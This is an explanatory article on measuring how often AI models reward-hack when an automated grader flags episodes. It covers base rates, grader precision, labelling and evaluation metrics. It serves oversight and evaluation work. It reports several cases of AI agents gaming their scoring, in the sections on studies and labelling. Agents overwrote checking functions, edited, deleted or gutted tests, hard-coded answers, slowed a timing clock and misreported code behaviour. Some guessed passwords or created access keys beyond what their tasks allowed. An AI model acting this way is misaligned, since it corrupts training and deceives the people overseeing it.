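# Estimating how often a model hacks its reward when hacks are rare and an automated grader raises the flags

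## Why most flags can be false when hacks are rare

Reward hacking is when an AI model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. It is mainly a problem in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the attempts, and training adjusts the model toward whatever earned the most reward. An episode is one complete attempt, recorded as a transcript. A large training run produces far more episodes than people can read, so developers use an automated grader, usually a prompted language model but sometimes a trained classifier, to flag episodes that appear to contain a hack. Developers often report the share of flagged episodes as the model's hack rate. When hacks are rare, that share can be many times the true rate, even with a good grader.

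### A model that rewrites its own test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small setting in which a hack is easy to recognize. The model plays an arithmetic game in which it must combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives two Python files and can edit both. One has a blank for the expression, and the other contains the function that checks the answer. If the model cannot find a correct expression, it can overwrite the checking function to always return True and receive the same reward as for a real solution.

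Arithmetic is easy to verify, so the researchers could run a second check that the model could not tamper with. They counted an episode as a hack when the model's own copy of the test passed but the expression was wrong. Most training tasks have no such exact second check, so developers use graders.

Even infrequent hacks are worth finding. Khalifa and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write solutions to the game, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks. The researchers trained other models on this collection and then put them through reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then hacked in over 96% of its final evaluation, but Llama3.1-8B's hack rate stayed near zero after the same training.

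*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical grader. A fixed prompt asks a language model to classify a response as reward hacking or clean, and to return its reasoning and a probability from 0 to 100. The threshold for a flag is 50. The paper tests six off-the-shelf models on about 5,000 responses with known labels. The best model classified 93% of them correctly. Depending on the model, the grader wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of clean responses.

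### Counting the flags

In a hypothetical run of 1,000,000 episodes, 500 contain a hack. The grader catches 90% of the hacks and wrongly flags 1% of the hack-free episodes, which is better than any of the six models that Quan and colleagues tested.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a hack | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Hack-free | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,445 | 989,555 | 1,000,000 |

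Prevalence, or the base rate, is the true share of episodes that contain a hack, here 500 of 1,000,000, or 0.05%. Sensitivity is the share of hacks that the grader flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of hack-free episodes that the grader flags, here 9,995 of 999,500, or 1%. Many papers give its complement, specificity, which is 99% here. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that contain a hack, here 450 of 10,445, or 4.3%. The flag rate is the share of all episodes that the grader flags, here 10,445 of 1,000,000, or 1.04%.

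The flag rate is about 21 times the hack rate, and nearly all of the excess is false alarms. The same grader would have raised 10,000 flags if the run had contained no hacks, so the 500 real hacks added only 445. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The grader's verdict is right on 99% of episodes, but a grader that never flagged anything would be right on 99.95%. The 50 missed hacks are spread among almost a million unflagged episodes, about one in 20,000, so a spot check is unlikely to find one.

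How much the low precision matters depends on what the developer does with the flags. Discarding every flagged episode before further training removes 450 hacks and 9,995 clean episodes, or 1% of the data. Many developers would accept that loss. But publishing 1.04% as the hack rate would greatly overstate how often the model hacks, because about 96% of the flagged episodes are clean.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

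The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The probability that a flagged episode is a hack equals the probability of a hack and a flag together, divided by the probability of a flag from any cause. A hack and a flag occur together with probability sensitivity × prevalence. A flag on a hack-free episode has probability false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence). So:

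precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the numbers above, this is 0.00045 / (0.00045 + 0.009995), or 4.3%. The reason is easier to see in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a hack by 90, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds start at 1 to 1,999, so a flag only raises them to about 1 to 22.

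Nothing about the grader has to change for its precision to collapse. Here is the same grader, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, on runs of a million episodes with different numbers of hacks:

| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% | 45.5% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 82.6% | 5.45% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31.1% | 1.45% |
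| 0.05% | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% | 1.04% |

When the true hack rate is 5%, the flag rate is fairly close to it, partly by luck, because the false alarms roughly offset the missed hacks. At lower hack rates, the flag rate levels off just above 1% and barely changes with the number of hacks.

The false-alarm rate therefore has to be small compared with the prevalence. For more than half of the flags to be true at a prevalence of 0.05%, the grader must raise fewer than one false alarm in about 2,200 hack-free episodes. For nine flags in ten to be true, the limit is about one in 20,000. Raising sensitivity helps much less here than reducing false alarms. Catching all 500 hacks would raise precision from 4.3% to 4.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 31%. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue behavior by AI agents, reports a similar contrast between two detectors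 at a prevalence of 8.1%. LLMJudge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and StaticGuard caught 86%, but their false-alarm rates were 5.6% and 78%. As a result, 60% of LLMJudge's alerts were true, compared with 8.9% of StaticGuard's.

A grader's precision on a test set rich in hacks therefore poorly predicts its precision on a training run where hacks are rare. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this gap on financial data, where official release calendars let them check every detection. Their detector scanned futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements. Its precision was 100% when every time window in the pool contained an announcement, 91% when 82% did, and 18% when about 10% did. A scaling error made the detector flag roughly a third of the windows without an announcement. The first pool couldn't reveal this error because it had no such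 windows.

### Base-rate neglect

Psychologists call it base-rate neglect, or the base-rate fallacy, when people judge a case by the specific evidence and ignore how common such cases are. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) reports an experiment that demonstrated it. One group of participants was told that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group was told that the numbers were 70 and 30. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. The odds should have been more than five times as high in the second group, but the average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

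The participants used the mix correctly when they knew nothing about a man, answering 30% in one group and 70% in the other. But when they read a description that Kahneman and Tversky had written to contain nothing relevant to the man's profession, they ignored the base rate, and the median answer in both groups was 50%. A grader's flag often comes with a paragraph of reasoning about the particular episode, and readers probably ignore the base rate in the same way when they see it, though the experiments did not test this.

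A taxi problem used in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) is closer to the grader's situation. In a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night. A witness who identifies either color correctly 80% of the time reports that the cab was Green. People asked how likely the cab was to be Green gave a median answer of 80%, but the correct answer is 41%. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Green ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Blue ones for Green, so only 12 of the 29 cabs reported as Green would be Green. In the terms used for graders, the witness has a flag rate of 29% and the prevalence is 15%.

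It is a mistake to conclude that this identification has an 80% chance of being right because the witness is right 80% of the time, since that ignores the mix of cabs. Bar-Hillel found that people kept making this mistake when the order of the information, the wording and the numbers changed. The journal version, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), attributes the mistake to how relevant each piece of information seems. People regard the mix of cabs as a coincidental fact about the city and the testimony as a fact about this cab, so they rely on the testimony. They do combine the two kinds of information when both seem equally relevant.

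The same problem arises in computer intrusion detection. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation that logs about 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Suppose the detector catches both. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it also raises about one false alarm a day, so two in three alarms are real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expected the security officer to have stopped paying attention by that point. Axelsson assumed the traffic figures rather than measuring them, but across a wide range of such figures, the false-alarm rate limits what the system can do, and even a large difference in the detection rate matters little.

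### The same calculation for AI monitors

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models that monitor other AI systems. The benchmark contains 1,000 step-by-step records of tasks, in ethical and unethical versions. The monitor sees only the steps before any overt misconduct and has to predict whether misconduct will follow. Because the two versions come in pairs, precision calculated directly on the test set would assume that half of all behavior is unethical. The paper instead calculates precision from each monitor's sensitivity and specificity, using the formula above with a prevalence of 8%. At that prevalence, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 44%.

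Of the seven models in the main comparison, Gemma3-27B missed the fewest unethical records, 14%, but its precision at 8% was 35%. GPT-5.4 had 100% precision but missed 31%. None of the seven met the researchers' lenient standard for an informative monitor, which was to miss at most a quarter of the unethical records with at least 70% precision.

The weak point is the 8%. It is roughly the share of users' chatbot queries that are malicious, and the researchers acknowledge that it is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. Reward hacks can be much rarer. Gemma3-27B's results imply a false-alarm rate of about 14%, and at a prevalence of 0.05% its precision would fall to roughly 0.3%. Even GPT-5.4, despite its perfect score, could raise mostly false flags. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of one in a thousand can easily get through a thousand ethical records without a false alarm,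 and at 0.05% prevalence that rate would make about three in four of GPT-5.4's flags false. Precision can be very low even when bad cases are less rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers, puts GPT-5.1's precision at 4.0% when 2% of the entries are bad, which means about 24 of every 25 flags are false.

### What a flag rate leaves open

A developer looking at 10,445 flags may want to know whether a particular episode is a hack, how common hacks are in the run, or whether hacks have become more common since the previous run, and each question needs different evidence.

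A flag raises the probability that an episode contains a hack from 0.05% to 4.3%, so a reviewer who reads flagged episodes will find a hack in about one of every 23 instead of one of every 2,000. That makes a flagged episode worth reading, but the reviewer can tell whether it is a hack only from its content, by checking whether the model changed the test file and whether its expression reaches the target. The 4.3% is an average over all flags. An episode in which the model plainly replaces the checking function with a line that returns True deserves far more suspicion than one with an odd comment in the code.

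A developer can estimate how common hacks are across a whole run without knowing which flags are true. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates prevalence from the flag rate and the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Checking the flags one by one is not enough on its own. A developer who checked all 10,445 flags without error would find 450 hacks but not the 50 that the grader missed.

A developer can detect a change in the number of hacks without knowing the true number, provided that the grader makes errors at the same rates in both runs. Suppose that hacks double from 500 to 1,000. Flags rise from 10,445 to 10,890, which is only 4% but still about three times the standard error of the difference between two runs of this size. Suppose instead that hacks stay at 500 and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.05%, perhaps because the newer episodes are longer or the tasks less familiar.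 Flags then rise to about 10,945. A developer who looked only at the flag counts could easily mistake this small increase in the false-alarm rate for a doubling of reward hacking.

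## Deciding what counts as a hack and labelling it correctly

In the running example, 500 episodes are known to contain a hack. In a real run, the developer has to decide which behavior counts as a hack and then find a way to recognize it without relying on the grader. A reference label is the verdict the developer treats as correct when checking the grader. Prevalence, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate all depend on these labels, so changing the definition of a hack can change all three even if the episodes and the grader stay the same.

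### Attempts, successes and borderline cases

Counting failed attempts can raise a hack rate by a factor of 37. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 episodes in which Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, worked on programming-contest problems. In some of them the model could edit the test file as well as its solution. Each episode has two labels. The attempt label applies if the final files show tampering with the tests, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the visible test inputs, or another way around the evaluation. The outcome label also requires the exploit to have worked, meaning that the submission passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set of 12. For the training episodes with editable tests, the labels give four different rates:

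| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an attempted shortcut | 11,003 of 56,617 | 19.4% |
| Episodes with a successful exploit | 294 of 56,617 | 0.5% |
| Problems with at least one attempt | 353 of 375 | 94% |
| Problems with at least one successful exploit | 52 of 375 | 14% |

The gap between attempts and successes depends on the setting. When the test file was read-only, the model attempted shortcuts in 20.1% of training episodes and succeeded in 15.8%.

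Jiang and colleagues argue that a monitor used in training should detect attempted hacks, even failed ones, because training should discourage the attempt itself. A developer who wants to know how much reward was undeserved needs to count successful hacks. Reward hacking in the strict sense means earning reward through a flaw, so the 500 hacks in the running example are all successes. A flag on a failed attempt is therefore a false alarm, even though the grader recognized the behavior correctly. An episode with several exploits counts as one hack.

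Whether a shortcut counts as a hack also depends on the instructions. In the read-only setting, the researchers told the model in the prompt that a solution could recognize the example inputs and print the expected outputs, and that this would count as success. A model that does this is arguably following instructions. When they removed this permission, along with the phrase "by any means necessary", the shortcut rate on the test problems fell from 22% to 0.9%. In the setting with editable tests, removing "by any means necessary" did not lower the rate.

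In other cases, the label depends on what the model was trying to do. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit most of the tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hard-coded answers 2.1% of the time. Another 20.7% of its submissions were what the researchers call heuristic solutions. In one, the agent solved small inputs by brute force and printed 0 for every large input, guessing in a comment that most large test cases had the answer 0. The researchers class heuristic solutions as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking, because these solutions might be the agent's best effort. Counting them as hacks would raise the hack rate from 2.1% to 22.8%.

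Google's Gemini CLI once edited the test script, apparently to fix a supposed error in how the script handled input and output, and the edit also removed the time limit. The researchers counted this as a hack, although the agent's solution was correct under the original script. They did not count five cases in which Gemini CLI deleted the test files after passing the tests, because the deletions did not improve its score.

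### Episodes, actions and tasks

A rate per action can look much lower than a rate per episode. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use. A completion is usually a single response, and a long session can contain hundreds. If every session had 200 completions and each affected session had exactly one circumvention, a rate of 0.01% per completion would be 2% per session.

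A rate per episode also doesn't show whether the hacks come from a few tasks or many. In the HackTrace test set with editable tests, three of the 190 problems account for 80% of the successful exploits. The developer could fix the tasks if the 500 hacks in the running example came from five badly written ones, but would have to change the model's behavior if they came from 500 different tasks.

Some studies report cheating as a share of successful attempts only. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an audit of 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark, found cheating in 37.1% of passes. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, and 26.1% of the time without cheating, so cheated passes were about 15% of all attempts. The paper contrasts the 37.1% with two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful traces. These figures don't show how much more common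 cheating has become, because the 0.3% has a different denominator and the three audits probably also differed in which models they covered and how closely they looked.

### Tests, file checks, judges and people

Gabor and colleagues compared several sources of labels on the same submissions. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and flagged a submission as suspect if it passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Across three agents, 14 submissions were flagged. Seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or failed on an unusual input. The held-out tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed every test because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly.

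Checking whether a test file has changed is easy and reliable, but it doesn't show why the file changed. It would have flagged all six times Gemini CLI edited or deleted test files, but the researchers counted only one of these as a hack. It cannot detect hard-coding, which accounted for 13 of the 14 hacks by the three agents. The check would be more useful in a setting like the HackTrace test set with editable tests, where 98.2% of shortcuts involved changing the tests.

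Seven language models also served as judges. Each received the problem and the final solution and classified the solution as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But every judge made at least three errors on the nine problems with faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Both of GPT-5's misses involved an incorrect test case. The judges were not given the tests, so code written to match a wrong expected answer could look like an honest bug.

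These results probably make the judges look better than they are. The researchers reviewed 27 cases by hand, nearly all of which an automated method had flagged. They spot-checked some of the others and assumed the rest were clean, so a hack that every method missed would count as clean. The comparison also contained only 12 hacks. On harder tasks, the independent evaluator METR found a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, against 1% for GPT-5 in EvilGenie.

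Labels also depend on how much of the episode the judge or reviewer sees. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. In one task, two language-model judges agreed on 41 hacks. The evidence for all 41 was in the record of the agent's steps and not directly visible in its code. A judge that saw only the final solution, as in EvilGenie, would probably have missed them.

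### How HackTrace assigned its labels

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge and gave it more information: the problem, the original and final test files, a structural comparison of the two, the final solution, and the results of the visible and hidden tests. The judge assigned each episode to one of eight categories, including honest and correct, honest but wrong, and the four kinds of shortcut that make up the attempt label. The hidden tests alone could not identify every shortcut, since 150 of the read-only episodes contained one and still passed them.

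To save effort, the researchers at first sent the judge only episodes that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and skipped those with almost no solution code. They then sampled 1,000 of the skipped episodes with editable tests and found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file without submitting any solution, so the rule for skipping episodes with little code had excluded them. Judging most of the skipped episodes added 8,413 shortcuts to the dataset, which showed that the first screen had missed about a quarter of the total.

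The researchers labeled another 36,661 episodes as clean without judging them, because they failed the visible tests and left the test file alone. In the sample, 5 of 901 such episodes contained a shortcut, which suggests a rate of about 0.55%. These labeling errors hardly matter in a dataset where about a fifth of episodes contain a shortcut, but if the true rate were 0.05%, errors on that scale would outnumber the hacks by about eleven to one.

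An outside annotator who had not seen the judge's labels then reviewed 305 episodes, using a language model to help read the code. The annotator agreed with the final labels in 97.0% of cases on whether there was a shortcut, but in only 78.5% on the exact category. In two of the nine disagreements about whether there was a shortcut, the judge had flagged a constant output that was the right answer for every input. The other seven were about what counts as a shortcut, such as whether breaking the test file does.

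### Auditing a reward model

In some training runs, a language model decides the reward, either as a trained reward model or as a prompted judge. The auditor then starts with the highly rewarded outputs and looks for bad ones, which gives a different hack rate. If 200,000 episodes in the running example earned full reward, including all 500 hacks, the rate among them would be 0.25% instead of 0.05%. The auditor also needs a reference that doesn't share the reward model's weaknesses.

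*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case in which the judge was badly wrong. Su trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o decided the reward by comparing each answer to a reference answer. After about 400 training steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of questions, rose from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs behaved this way.

Su then checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its significant words. On a fixed set of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, well below the peak, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the reference. (The post's summary calls the 6.7% a share of the accepted answers, but its table gives it as a share of all answers.) About 85% of the accepted answers lacked the reference. Text matching can miss correct answers that use different words, but that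 is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The model had learned a format that GPT-4o graded more favorably, with headings, bullet points and sections titled "Key context". To test this, Su had GPT-4o add similar structure to the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and the judged accuracy of those answers rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Rerunning the judge would not have exposed the problem, because its grades were consistent. In five runs on the trained model's answers, judged accuracy stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of the answers received the same grade every time.

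### Where careful reviewers struggle

Anthropic found hacks especially hard to label when its models operated computers through a graphical interface, where a model can reach a result in many ways. If the developer blocks the terminal, for example, the model may run code through the browser's console or a bookmark that contains JavaScript. According to the system card, model-based classifiers often have trouble determining whether something should count as a hack because the tasks and environments are so complex.

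Manual review early in the Mythos 5.1 training run found one such problem. Some tasks opened on a login screen, but the prompt did not supply the right credentials. The tasks rewarded models for guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys. Anthropic treated guessing a password as a hack even though the tasks offered no legitimate way in. It then audited every computer-use environment and found that about half either encouraged hacking or left an accessible way to do it. Because this is a share of environments, it is little help in estimating how many episodes contained a hack. Earlier testing had missed these flaws partly because it used older models that could not find some of the hacks.

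Reviewers can also dismiss a correct flag. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) describes running a cheating benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated far less than earlier models. On a first skim of the episodes the grader had flagged, the model's explanations made the flags look like grader errors. A closer look showed that the grader had been right, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code and the difference materially changed what its solutions did. This mistake may be more likely when hacks are rare, because a reviewer who has just dismissed 20 false alarms has good reason to expect another.

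### Small labelling errors and rare hacks

Suppose reviewers read all 1,000,000 episodes in the running example, recognize all 500 hacks, and wrongly confirm 0.5% of the clean episodes. That adds 4,998 false hacks, ten times the number of real ones, and the reported rate is 0.55%, or 11 times the true rate. Reading a random sample doesn't help. Among 10,000 episodes, the reviewers would find about 5 real hacks and 50 false ones. Overlooking hacks affects the count much less here, since missing one in ten would lower it by only 50. To keep the reported rate within 10% of the truth, the reviewers could wrongly confirm no more than about one clean episode in 20,000.

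If the reviewers read only the grader's 10,445 flags, the same error rate produces 50 false confirmations. With the 450 real hacks among the flags, they would report 500 hacks, which is correct only because the false confirmations happen to offset the 50 hacks that the grader missed. But the flagged clean episodes are the ones that look most like hacks, so reviewers will probably make more mistakes on them. At a 5% error rate, they would report about 950 hacks.

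Bad labels can also make the grader look better or worse than it is. In the full review, 4,998 of the 5,498 episodes labelled as hacks are clean. If the grader flags 1% of those, as it does other clean episodes, its sensitivity will appear to be 9% instead of 90%. If the grader makes the same mistakes as the reviewers and flags all 4,998, its sensitivity will appear to be 99%.

High agreement between reviewers is therefore not enough to show that their labels are correct. Two reviewers who called every episode clean would agree perfectly but miss every hack. The two BaitBench judges agreed on 97.8% of GPT-5.4's runs. That is impressive when hacks are common, but if only 0.05% of episodes are hacks, disagreement on 2.2% of episodes is 44 times the rate the developer wants to measure.

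### Better labels and their costs

Double review is the most direct remedy. In the full review above, a second reviewer would need to read only the 5,498 episodes that the first had called hacks. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, about 25 false hacks would remain and the reported rate would be only 5% too high. But people find the same episodes confusing. If the second reviewer repeated one in ten of the first's mistakes, 500 false hacks would remain and the reported rate would be double the true rate. Requiring both reviewers to agree also loses real hacks. If each independently missed 10%, only 405 of the 500 would be counted.

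Thorough labeling took roughly 800 hours for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer use. Three people independently labeled each recorded attempt, disagreements went to a further review, and the hard cases were rechecked. Adding language-model judges takes less human time, but they may share the same blind spots. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which compares four such judges on 2,272 trials, cautions that their agreement is not evidence that any of them is more accurate.

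Written criteria help with disagreements about where to draw the line, which accounted for seven of the nine disagreements in the HackTrace audit. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle risk, six annotators agreed on definitions before the main work began. They did not see the model judge's labels, so they could not copy its mistakes. Criteria take time to write, and reviewers who apply them consistently can still be wrong. When a model finds an exploit nobody anticipated, the developer must revise the criteria and then either relabel old episodes or accept that the old and new rates are not comparable.

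An "unclear" label spares reviewers from guessing but makes the rate less certain. If reviewers marked 1,000 episodes in the running example as unclear and labeled the rest correctly, the reported hack rate could range from 0% to 0.15%, depending on how many of the 500 hacks were among the unclear episodes and how the developer counted those episodes. Reviewers also agree less when the labels are finer. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) measures agreement among three language-model reviewers with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.82 when the reviewers could only flag or clear a submission, but 0.60 to 0.63 when they had four labels, including "uncertain" and "attempted".

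Some researchers drop unclear cases. AURA-Eval removed eight samples after annotation, some because more than one label was defensible. This makes the reference labels cleaner but the test easier. In EvilGenie, most of the judges' errors came from the few problems with faulty tests. A grader tested without such cases will look more accurate than it is in a training run that still contains them.

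## Measuring how often the grader misses hacks and raises false alarms

A developer measures sensitivity by running the grader on episodes that the reference labels identify as hacks, and the false-alarm rate by running it on clean episodes. Each calculation uses only one group, so the two samples can come from different sources and in any proportion. Suppose the grader flags 180 of 200 hacks and 50 of 5,000 clean episodes. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. Its precision on this collection is 78%, but that figure doesn't carry over to the running example, because precision depends on prevalence and hacks make up 4% of this collection but only 0.05% of the running example.

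### Finding hacks and clean episodes

Random sampling is a slow way to collect rare hacks. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a developer would have to label about 400,000 episodes to find 200 hacks. METR instead searched its existing evaluation runs when it built MALT, a dataset of labeled agent transcripts. It looked for unusual scores and for keywords such as "cheating" and "exploit", used some automated classification, and reviewed every hack by hand before including it. This produced 103 unprompted reward hacks.

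A search like this favors obvious hacks, so the grader's sensitivity may look higher than it is. Collecting hacks only from the grader's own flags is worse, because the measured sensitivity would be 100% no matter how many hacks the grader missed. Even obvious hacks can get past a grader. In one run, METR asked an agent to speed up a piece of code, and the agent slowed down the clock that the scoring script read, making the code look 1,000 times faster. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0, on the grounds that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

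Clean episodes are plentiful, but the sample of them has to include honest failures as well as successes. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested monitors on an agent that had to match orders to delivery records. The agent could inflate its visible score by dropping orders from the list or marking unfinished ones complete. An honest agent could also score too high if it recorded a wrong quantity. With one prompt, a small Llama model caught 13 of 14 exploit attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With a second prompt, it flagged none of the failures but caught only 4 of the exploits. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 exploits and flagged 1 failure with the second prompt.

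These counts are too small to give precise rates. The 95% interval for Gemini's sensitivity runs from 39% to 84%, and the interval for its false-alarm rate on honest failures runs from 1% to 15%. Even with 100 hacks, a grader that caught 87 of them could plausibly have a sensitivity from 79% to 92%.

### Why accuracy, F1 and AUROC say little about rare hacks

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, their harmonic mean, which equals twice the number of true flags divided by the sum of twice the true flags, the false flags and the missed hacks. Researchers often calculate both on a balanced test set, in which half of the episodes are hacks. Three hypothetical graders show how much such a test can hide:

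| Grader | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, balanced set | F1, balanced set | Precision at 0.05% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 89.1% | 0.1% | 94.5% | 0.942 | 31% |
| Running example | 90% | 1% | 94.5% | 0.942 | 4.3% |
| Lenient | 99% | 10% | 94.5% | 0.947 | 0.5% |

All three graders have the same accuracy, and the lenient one has the highest F1, even though it would raise almost 100,000 false alarms in a million episodes.

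On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. This average, called balanced accuracy, can be calculated on any test set. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing a judge to compare models, because the difference between two models' flag rates equals the difference between their true rates times (sensitivity − false-alarm rate). This factor is 0.89 for all three graders in the table, so an increase from 500 to 1,000 hacks adds 445 flags with any of them.

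The argument leaves out random variation in the number of false alarms. For the lenient grader, 445 flags is only about one standard error of the difference between two runs, so the developer could easily miss the doubling. For the strict grader, it is nearly eight standard errors. Collot and colleagues tested their recommendation in a simulation with prevalences between 1% and 50%, where models usually differ by much more than this.

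AUROC is the most common summary for graders that give a score instead of a yes or no. Each threshold on the score gives a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean episode, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

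AUROC doesn't depend on how common hacks are, but it weights all false-alarm rates equally. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of the full range, so a grader's performance there contributes at most 0.001 to its AUROC, even if it catches every hack.

A grader with a higher AUROC can catch fewer hacks when false alarms must be rare. Jiang and colleagues tested two baseline detectors. The classifier that used 22 features of the final code and tests had an AUROC of 0.981, and the one that used word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.933. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the word-frequency classifier caught 71% of shortcuts, while the 22-feature classifier caught 44%.

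Sensitivity can also drop sharply when AUROC drops only slightly. For *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of exploits by AI agents, GPT-5.4 scored exploits and 2,352 legitimate runs. When the researchers removed the agent's commentary and left only its actions and their results, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.92, while sensitivity at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 44%.

### The argument from privacy attacks

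Privacy researchers had the same problem with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a person's record was in a model's training data. Suppose an attack identifies one member in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about everyone else. The attack seriously violates the privacy of the people it identifies, but its AUROC is 0.5005, barely better than chance.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) therefore recommends plotting the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale and reporting sensitivity at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. One earlier attack had zero sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. *LeakBoost* (2026) still follows this practice, reporting sensitivity at low false-alarm rates as a main result and treating AUROC as supplementary.

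The same measure suits rare hacks, because a flag is weak evidence of a hack unless false alarms are even rarer than hacks. However, a developer who wants to count hacks has to catch a good share of them, while an attacker gains from just a few certain identifications. A grader that caught one hack in 1,000 would probably miss all 500 in the running example.

A developer who expects a prevalence of about 0.05% should report sensitivity at false-alarm rates of 0.05% and 0.005%. If the grader still caught 90% of hacks at those rates, its precision would be 47% and 90%, respectively. Sensitivity at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% is also worth reporting, mainly for comparison with other studies.

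### The rule of three

A small clean sample can make the false-alarm rate look like zero. If the true rate is f, the probability that n independent clean episodes produce no false alarms is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

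The small Llama monitor flagged none of 35 honest failures, but its false-alarm rate on such episodes could still be about 8%. METR's reviewers confirmed 1,014 benign runs for MALT. A grader that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, six times the prevalence in the running example.

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.005%, a tenth of that prevalence, a developer needs 3 / 0.00005 = 60,000 clean episodes with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 95,000 episodes, and two raise it to about 126,000. The grader is likely to pass only if its true rate is well below the limit. A grader with a true rate of 0.005% would raise three false alarms on average in 60,000 clean episodes and would have a 5% chance of raising none. For an even chance of raising none, its true rate would have to be about 0.001%.

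To measure the false-alarm rate, the developer can run the grader on 60,000 random episodes from the training run and have reviewers read only the flagged ones. The rest can be counted as clean, because the few missed hacks among them barely change the total number of clean episodes. Reviewers have to read the flagged episodes because some are real hacks. The sample would contain about 30 hacks, and a grader with 90% sensitivity would flag 27 of them. A developer who assumed that the whole sample was clean would count those 27 as false alarms and report a rate of 0.045%, even if the grader had made no mistakes on clean episodes. Mislabeling just a few flagged episodes would also change the result.

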